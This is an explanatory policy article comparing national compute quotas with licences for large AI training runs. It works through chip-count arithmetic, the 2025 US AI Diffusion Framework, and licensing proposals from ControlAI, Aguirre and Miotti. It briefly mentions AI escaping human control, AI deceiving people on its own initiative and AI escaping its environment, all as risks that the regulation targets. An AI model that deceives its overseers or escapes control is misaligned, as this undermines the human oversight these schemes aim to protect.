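# National compute quotas and licences for training runs: two ways to limit dangerous AI by international agreement

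## Chips, operations and training runs

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI developers need. Compute is also the main target of proposals for an international agreement to limit dangerous AI. Their proponents fear that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used one to build a weapon or if one escaped human control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight such proposals and describes the agreements as resting largely on control of hardware. An agreement could ration compute among countries or require permission for the largest uses of it. Much of the difference between these two approaches lies in what they count.

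### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, is now the field's standard unit of comparison. It cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

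A data centre houses the chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work on one job. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, or more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). In August 2024 the largest data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since. By mid-2026 the largest had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that facility's power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts and its cost at $35 billion.

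A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous job in which chips repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model does well at whatever the developer is training it to do. A finished model may be the product of several runs. The first large run teaches it to predict text or other data. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model with its parameters fixed, whether to answer customers, help with research or produce data for further training.

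Training and inference use the same arithmetic on the chip, so an operator can switch a chip between them by loading different software. Reinforcement learning combines both in a single job, since every attempt the model makes is inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how the largest American technology companies rent out their chips, supply in-house AI labs with them, and use them to run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI could not tell which of these three uses is the biggest. Companies also let competitors use their chips. SpaceXAI launched the Colossus 1 data centre in 2024, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user.

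The training run that produces a product can be a fairly small part of a developer's computing. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A rule about single large runs would therefore not cover much of this activity, while a cap on chips would affect all of it, including answering customers' queries.

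### Chips held, operations per second, total operations

A rule can limit the chips that a country or company holds (a stock), the operations per second those chips can perform (a capacity), or the total operations they perform for a job or in a year (a use). Capacity is measured in FLOP/s and use in FLOP, where one FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single multiplication or addition. A haulage firm could similarly measure the lorries it owns, the tonnage they could move in a day, and the tonnage they moved last year.

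The number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure relies on the chips' specified peak speed, but performance also depends on memory and the links between chips, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A quota in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

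Stock, capacity and use fit together in one formula:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

Take H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so in 16-bit arithmetic the same chip manages about 10^15. Assume that it achieves 40% of this in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. One H100 then performs

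10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year,

and a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 8,000 H100s for a year. For scale, the largest known run as of mid-2026 was the one behind SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate. More chips shorten the job in proportion:

| H100s at work | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
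| 8,000 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 32,000 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days |
| 700,000 | 4 days | 3 weeks |

The 40% is an assumption, and the number of chips needed depends on it. At 30% the year-long run needs about 10,600 chips, and at 50% about 6,300. Using the same share throughout also makes the bottom row optimistic, since it gets harder to keep chips busy as more of them work on one job. Precision matters even more. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips perform twice as many operations, so 4,000 are enough. Common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so a treaty that counted operations would have to specify their precision.

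In this formula, more time can make up for fewer chips, which is a problem for both kinds of rule. A country capped at 8,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. A ceiling of 10^26 operations on each run does not limit the number of runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, enough for about 220 runs of that size in a year if it used them for nothing else.

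### Why regulators reach for compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They identify three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, install and plug in.

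From this they derive four properties that make compute governable. One is that compute is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and a lot of electricity. This is true of giant sites, but it is much harder to say how small a site inspectors could still find.

Compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to deliver it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which shows that a government can enforce such a refusal, but also that smugglers can get around it. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

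Compute is also quantifiable, though Sastry and colleagues seem too optimistic in writing that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". A chip's specification sheet gives its peak speed, but the number of operations used in a particular run depends on how hard the chips worked and for how long, and it is the operator who has that information. Even the number of chips is uncertain to outsiders. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales estimates span a factor of about two, even though companies discuss chip sales with their shareholders every quarter. Inspectors with legal powers would do better than researchers reading earnings reports, but they would still need to be given access.

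The last property, a concentrated supply chain, has the firmest evidence. A handful of companies design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Apart from Huawei, nearly all of them send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, which does most of its production in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip, and a shortage of this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new chips altogether, because there are so few plants to shut. After American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, it built a separate manufacturing chain, and its Ascend chips made up roughly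 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Sastry and colleagues also listed weaknesses: better algorithms and hardware make a given limit less effective, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them. The mechanisms they discussed included an international registry of AI chips, physical limits on networking between chips to cap cluster size, and a scheme in which several parties share control over risky training runs. These are early forms of the two designs compared here. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

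### How many chips there are and who has them

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The count includes any delivered chips that are not yet installed or that owners have since retired.

A world total goes out of date within months. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. The capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU alone came to about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. If additions through 2026 kept to the trend, the stock at the end of the year would be around 50 million H100-equivalents, but this is an extrapolation from growth rates. Negotiators who set a quota as an absolute number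 of chips would have to decide how to account for this growth.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an Epoch AI total of 20.2 million chips into 15.7 million owned by named companies, 1.12 million owned by Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million owned by a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Although they call the units chips, the figures are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its ownership data.

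The companies that train the most advanced models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's median estimates for compute in use in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five medians come to about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's 20.2 million. The rest was serving other cloud customers, ranking advertisements or running at smaller firms.

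AI compute is just as concentrated by location. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5%. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the sixty largest AI data centres, counting sites still under construction.

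China's share depends a good deal on the method. It is about 10% by location in the customs data and under 6% by ownership in the breakdown above, which leaves out smuggled chips. The two estimates also cover different dates, so they are not directly comparable. A treaty that limits countries could not work without an accounting rule that decides which country each chip counts against. For example, an American company might own a chip, keep it in Finland and rent it to a French developer, and the rule would have to assign it to one of the three countries.

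### The two designs

A national compute quota caps one country's compute, measured in chips held, chips imported or operations used in a given period. A licensing system requires a developer to get permission, either for each training run above a set size (a run licence) or to train large models at all (a developer licence). No international agreement of either kind is in force.

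## What a national compute quota would limit

Governments have to decide what a national quota would limit before they can argue about its size. It could limit the chips a country holds, the chips it imports, the total operations it runs in a year, or only the operations that go into developing AI.

### What the number counts

Any of the four measures could hold a country with 50,000 H100-equivalents at roughly that level, but each leaves it different ways to do more.

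A cap on chips held limits a country to 50,000 H100-equivalents. The country may still run those chips continuously, use them all on one model, and rent more abroad. If the treaty counted physical chips instead of H100-equivalents, the country could more than double its compute by replacing its H100s with Google's TPUv7.

A cap on imports does not cover chips already in the country or chips the country makes itself. Most countries make no AI chips, so for them an import cap becomes a cap on chips held as the old stock wears out. It would constrain China much less, because Huawei has its own manufacturing chain. One practical advantage of an import cap is that the exporting country can administer it alone, using its own licence records.

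A cap on operations per year does not limit the number of chips. The country could own 500,000 H100s and use up its allowance in about five weeks, or keep most of them switched off. Either way, it would have ten times its permitted capacity available on the day it left the agreement.

The narrowest version of the quota caps only the compute used to develop AI and exempts the compute that serves customers. This would cost an economy that relies on AI products much less. For example, only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 would have counted toward the cap. But the two uses are hard to separate, because a model that answers customers' queries can also generate training data for its successor. Unless the treaty counted all inference whose output is used in training, an operator could classify a good deal of its development as customer service.

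### A ceiling on runs is a different rule

The phrase "compute cap" often refers to a worldwide ceiling on the size of any single training run, as in the proposed treaty for a global compute cap. A ceiling of 10^25 operations would apply equally to a country with 14 million H100-equivalents and to one with a few hundred. The first country could complete about 18,000 runs of that size in a year. A quota would restrict the country's total compute, but it would allow a single run as large as the country's chips could manage. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" in another sense, for physical limits on the links between chips.

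Most treaty proposals limit the size of individual training runs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give numbers. These four would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of them would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak of about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The comparison contains no national totals. One recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid post-training above 10^23 operations and would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in any country. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency would agree limits on computation with its member states, and each state would then make them law. Such an agency could allocate national totals, but the proposal as described does not have it do so.

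Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing a national quota in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They would cap the world's production of high-performance chips. Countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would divide production quotas among their manufacturers. An international agreement or an alliance of chip producers would coordinate the quotas. National regulators would issue the licences, and international inspection teams would help them check company records against factory output and shipments.

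This plan divides the right to make chips among countries. A country without factories would get no production quota but could still buy as many chips as it could afford. Much of the burden would fall on Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing, while most of the chips would presumably still go to the United States. The plan would slow growth in the world total without determining which countries get the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate ceiling of 10^25 operations for individual training runs from the same proposal.

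### Who gets how much

If governments wanted national totals, they would need a rule for dividing the world's compute. Sastry and colleagues listed redistribution across countries among the possible uses of compute policy, but choosing a formula would be difficult because the candidates produce very different results.

Suppose a treaty had frozen the world's compute stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, about its level at the end of 2025. The table below divides that stock in four ways. The starting shares are Epoch AI's estimates by location (72% for the United States and 10% for China), plus 5% for the European Union, which is probably slightly too high. Equal shares assume 193 countries. The 2:1 ratio is arbitrary and used for illustration.

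| Allocation rule (millions of H100-equivalents) | United States | China | European Union | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 14.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Equal share for each country | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 17.0 |
| Population | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| 2:1 between the United States and China, others unchanged | 10.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Setting quotas by current holdings favours the United States, and is the only one of the four rules under which it would not have to give up chips. It also rewards whoever adds chips fastest before the counting date. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so a government that expected the treaty would have a strong reason to buy early.

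Dividing the quota equally among countries would give each about 104,000 H100-equivalents. Small states would do best, since Luxembourg would get as much as India, and the European Union would do well only because it has 27 members. The United States would lose over 99% of its chips and China about 95%. Dividing the quota by population is easier to defend as a principle, and would move most of the allowance to countries that have very little compute. The United States would still have to give up about 94% of its chips, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that.

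Setting a ratio between rivals avoids having to decide how much compute every other country should get. The naval powers set such ratios for battleships in 1922. At a 2:1 ratio between the United States and China, with their combined total unchanged, the United States would remove about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and China could add the same number. The two governments could also reach the ratio without removing any chips if China built up to half the American level, but the world total would then rise.

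American law already contains a kind of ratio. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US Commerce Department handles applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, provided that, among other conditions, total shipments of the product to China and Macau stayed at or below 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. This condition limits shipments of one product and sets no total for China. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, and the allowance would grow with American sales.

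### The American country quotas of 2025

Detailed country quotas have been law once, under the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Framework or AI Diffusion Rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It was a US export control. The countries with quotas had not agreed to them, and the United States had no quota of its own.

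The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it could apply to chips made in Taiwan. The bureau divided the world into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau would by default refuse licences for these places. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

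Each middle-tier country had the same allocation, 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the allocation was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic the chip is half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Using TPP therefore avoids some of the ambiguity about precision in counting operations.

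An exporter had to attach a purchase order to its licence application and state the order's total processing performance (TPP). The bureau would add up the licences for each country, presume approval up to the country's allocation, and refuse applications after that. In effect this capped imports, although on paper it capped the chips a country held. The bureau planned to count export licences from January 2025, so chips already in the country did not count towards the allocation. Licensed chips that later broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting, which made room for new imports.

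There were several ways around the country total, and the framework provided all of them deliberately:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100-equivalents | Counts against the country's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after the government gives security assurances | Up to twice as much | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
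| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Company with national approval | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Company with universal approval | 7% of the company's compute in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

Companies earned approval by meeting security requirements. Any company based outside the bottom tier could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. Only companies from the top tier could get universal approval, which let them build data centres in many countries. A company with universal approval could place at most 25% of its AI compute outside the top tier, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms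 that chips for companies with either kind of approval did not count against the country's allocation.

These exceptions were large. In 2027 a single company with national approval could have held more than six times its host country's allocation, and several such companies could have operated there at once. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so with universal approval it could have placed 350,000 of them in, say, Malaysia. Small orders from thirty unrelated buyers in one year could have matched the country's whole three-year allocation. The 50,000 was a default for buyers the American government had not vetted, so a country could contain much more compute than that.

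### The case for the rule and the case against

The bureau wanted to keep chips from adversaries while still letting foreign companies benefit from AI and American companies use sites abroad. Every chip sent abroad adds to the risk that an adversary will get it, and the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It therefore chose to keep the largest clusters in countries where it saw little risk of diversion and to let everyone else have enough chips for work behind the frontier. It set the allowances for nationally approved companies at about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that it expected the most advanced models to need.

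The bureau also argued on general safety grounds that staged access would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop protections, before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world. It pointed out that customers in any country could still use American models over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on that. A three-year schedule would let companies plan.

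The most detailed criticism comes from Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Harithas accepts much of the logic in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Less compute in the middle tier would leave less to divert to China, and the American government would not have to watch every data centre. But he expects the affected countries to resent the rule. Its supporters replied that most of these countries were never going to train frontier models anyway. Harithas writes that this is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try". He thinks some would work together to build a mid-level chip and software industry, good enough for most uses and outside American control, rather than climb into the top tier or move towards China.

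Malaysia was the hardest case because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the latest Nvidia chips. At around 1,000 watts a chip, 50,000 H100s would use about 50 megawatts of that. Approved foreign companies could have filled some of the remaining space, and Harithas expected owners with loans to repay to lease to them. Malaysia could therefore have kept many of its data centres but would have had less say over who used them. The effects varied within the tier, however, and the framework made chips easier to get for some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia who had previously needed a licence for every chip.

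Harithas also argues that the caps would shrink as chips improved. He converts 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, then 13,000 GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 of whatever was on sale in 2027. His arithmetic is right, but the allocation was set in TPP, so the smaller number of chips would have the same total speed. The country would fall behind only relative to others. That relative decline was even steeper than he suggests. 50,000 H100s were over 60% of the largest data centre in the world in August 2024 and about 7% of the largest in mid-2026. Any fixed quota shrinks in relative terms as computing power grows elsewhere. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the quota is meant to preserve a country's standing or to limit what it can do.

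Harithas's last main objection was that the framework would push middle-tier developers towards efficient open models and strengthen China, the leading contributor to open-source AI. The framework also required licences to export the parameters of advanced models, including those trained abroad on American chips, but it exempted models whose parameters the developer had published. Middle-tier developers would therefore have had a reason to publish theirs.

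### Withdrawal, and the rules since

CSIS expected the Trump administration to keep the framework and probably extend it. But on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and the bureau said it would not enforce it in the meantime. The country quotas were never enforced, so nobody can measure whether they would have reduced smuggling, held back AI development in the middle tier or driven countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the predictions made by Harithas and the bureau remain untested.

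The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies decided for themselves how much of it to follow. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the withdrawal was itself a rule. The bureau formally removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

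The rule that replaced it restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers in those five countries with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above that level must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

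None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists sets a limit on a country's total compute. The government now examines buyers and users, and it counts remotely accessed compute by who uses it, whereas the 2025 quotas counted compute by where the chips were located.

### What 50,000 chips could do

The American quota is still useful as a worked example, because it is possible to calculate what it would have allowed. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a country at its limit would have had

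50,000 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year.

That is enough for six training runs of 10^26 operations, one after another, each taking about 58 days. Using more of the chips' capacity would allow more runs, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the number. This assumes the chips are in one cluster, or in well-connected ones, and are used only for these runs.

The country could also have spent most of the year's operations on one run of 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's, which would have taken about 290 days and left time for another run of 10^26. It could instead have trained 63 models at 10^25, roughly the level where CSIS places GPT-4, or trained nothing and used every chip to serve hospitals, banks and schools. The quota would have treated all of these uses alike because they come to the same total.

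The bureau judged that models trained with 10^26 operations would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security, and it would normally have refused to let their parameters go to a middle-tier country. Yet the same country could have trained six such models a year within its allocation of 50,000 chips, so the allocation was a loose limit on any particular level of capability. The two parts of the framework are easier to reconcile if the main aim was to keep other countries behind the leaders, whose largest data centre had fourteen times the allocation by mid-2026.

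Harithas thought that middle-tier countries would probably lack the compute for runs beyond 10^26 operations. This could well have been true if many buyers had shared the allocation, as the first-come, first-served system made likely. But a government that reserved the chips for one national project would have had enough. Even a single buyer could have used the exemption for small orders to get 1,700 H100s without a licence, enough to finish a run of 10^25 operations in less than six months. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs larger than 10^25 operations worldwide.

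## What a licence for a training run would require

Under run licences, a developer needs a regulator's permission before each training run above a set size. The regulator looks at what the developer plans to train, how much compute the run will use and what precautions the developer will take. Its decision doesn't depend on the country's total compute, which a quota would limit.

### Five rules that look alike

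People use the word "licensing" for several rules, which differ in what the regulator sees and when.

| Rule | What the regulator approves | When | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run licence | One training run | Before the run starts | Runs below the threshold |
| Developer licence | The organisation | Before its first large run | Further runs within the licence's terms |
| Data-centre licence | The site or its operator | Before it runs chips above a set total speed | Whatever customers do there, unless the licence has conditions on it |
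| Approval before release | The finished model | After training | Training the model and using it inside the company |
| Notification | Nothing | Before, during or after training | Everything, once the developer has told the regulator |

A company that trained five models above the threshold in a year would need five run licences but only one developer licence. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for focusing regulation on the company. Rules would apply to a developer when, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. They could cover the experiments and smaller runs that a run licence would largely miss. But the regulator would not know about each large run in advance unless the licence required the company to report it.

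If a company needs approval only before release, it could train a model and use it for its own research without approval, and someone could steal the model in the meantime. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that checks on finished systems come too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer them.

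A government could use several of these rules together. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a regime with separate licences for the hardware, for creating a frontier model and for distributing it. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a Cambridge research programme, proposes licences or formal peer review for high-risk training, with criminal liability for anyone who trains a very high-risk model without a licence.

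### From application to appeal

No proposal describes the whole procedure in detail, so this example combines steps from several. Suppose a company wants to use 100,000 H100s for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 58 days.

The company's application would name the data centre and give the planned number of operations, the number format and the training method. The regulator would also need to know which existing models will supply starting parameters or training data, since the new model inherits some of their abilities. The licence would need to allow a margin above the planned total, because a developer may want to extend a run that is going well. With a margin of 10%, the company could continue for nearly six more days before it had to apply again.

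A licence would also depend on safety evidence, but the proposals disagree about who has to prove what. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) puts the burden on the developer, who must convince the regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Inconclusive evidence would therefore block a training run, whereas it would let the run go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger. Suitable evidence, Miotti suggests, could include a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti bases this approach on nuclear regulation, which sets a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk a reactor may impose on its neighbours. Reactor engineers can estimate such risks partly from decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records for a new model.

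A regulator who approved the run would attach conditions, such as protection against theft, limits on who may use the model inside the company, and a share of the compute reserved for tests. Inspectors could test checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that developers save at intervals during training. In MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, inspectors would monitor the run and pause it if they found something alarming. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would perform a licensed amount of training, then stop until they received new permission.

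Suspending a run is technically simple, because the developer can later resume from the last checkpoint. It may also cost the company less than leaving the chips idle would, since it could use them to serve customers in the meantime. Getting the order to the right people quickly is harder. Miotti recommends drills every few months, in which the government might have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

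The proposals include very little about appeals. A court that took six months to review a suspension would be too slow for a 58-day run, especially if a competitor were training a similar model. One reader commenting on *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, suggested that the regulator should control the off-switch and that companies could sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. The regulator could then act quickly in an emergency, and disputes would be settled afterwards. An international agreement would also have to specify which court decides appeals. If a national court could overturn the refusal of a licence, other countries would be relying on that court as well as on the regulator.

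### ControlAI's three licences

*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for twenty years. Countries would start with national laws and institutions, then create international ones that could withstand rivalry between states. They would work towards transformative AI under human control only after that. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a licensing system for the national phase. Governments that already have AI safety institutes would turn them into independent regulators.

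A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The application would have to include a detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that posed unacceptable risks. The brief refers to licensing "developers" but sets the threshold per model. It doesn't say whether one licence could cover several runs, which would make it closer to a developer licence.

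Data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. That is the peak speed of about 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 50 in 8-bit. At 40% of peak, 100 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover many sites too small to finish a licensed run in a useful time. The low threshold makes more sense as a way to gather information. Operators would have to track their hardware and identify their customers, and a regulator with records from many small sites might notice one developer using several of them.

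The third licence is for applications built on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the developer had significantly increased the model's capabilities, and somebody would have to determine case by case whether that had happened.

The brief sets no maximum number of operations. It prohibits certain systems whatever their size, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment or improve other AI systems. A regulator could punish violations by revoking licences, deleting the system or pursuing criminal charges. Readers of *A Narrow Path* objected to the prohibition on AI improving AI, and one thought it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reply was that it applied only to systems found by mathematical optimisation, not to software written by humans. But as another comment pointed out, optimisation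 produces the parameters of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today, so this narrows the prohibition much less than it seems to.

### Aguirre's ceiling and tiers

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combines licences with a fixed ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*. The example in its appendixes sets the ceiling at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. The training limit is about twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. American companies would have to register runs above 10^25 operations, the threshold at which ControlAI would require a licence.

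Below the ceiling, the rules depend on whether a model is strong in autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (doing tasks nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts).

| Model | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
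| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk, plus requirements such as an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above the ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Only a model strong in all three respects would need something like a run licence. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so its developer could have trained it without telling anyone, provided the run stayed below the registration threshold.

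Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer's own government would approve the training plan, but every country where people could use the model would have a say on its release. Other governments would therefore have no vote on training, the stage at which Hausenloy and colleagues argue the danger may already arise.

Aguirre's method of counting operations is stricter than the usual one because it adds up all the computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any other model that produced its data. Suppose a developer performs 10^25 operations to train a small model on text written by a model that took 5 × 10^26. The usual count for the small model is 10^25, but Aguirre's is 5.1 × 10^26. His method would also make it less useful to split a large run into several smaller ones. Abandoned trials don't count if a human decided to discard them, and neither does computation that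 came before a human made a "significant change" to the input. A treaty would need to define "significant change" much more exactly, because developers could otherwise exclude earlier computation by lightly editing the input.

Liability would give developers another reason to seek approval. By default, companies would be strictly liable for harm done by AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it had an approved safety case, or if its model was small, weak, narrow or passive. Liability could work well for harms a company can pay for, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

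### Miotti's treaty: a line with no licence above it

At the extreme, a regulator would license no training run above a certain size. Miotti (2023) drafts such a rule in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Countries would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 operations. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers and users would have to show that they follow appropriate regulations and safeguards. The parties would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower both thresholds as algorithms improve.

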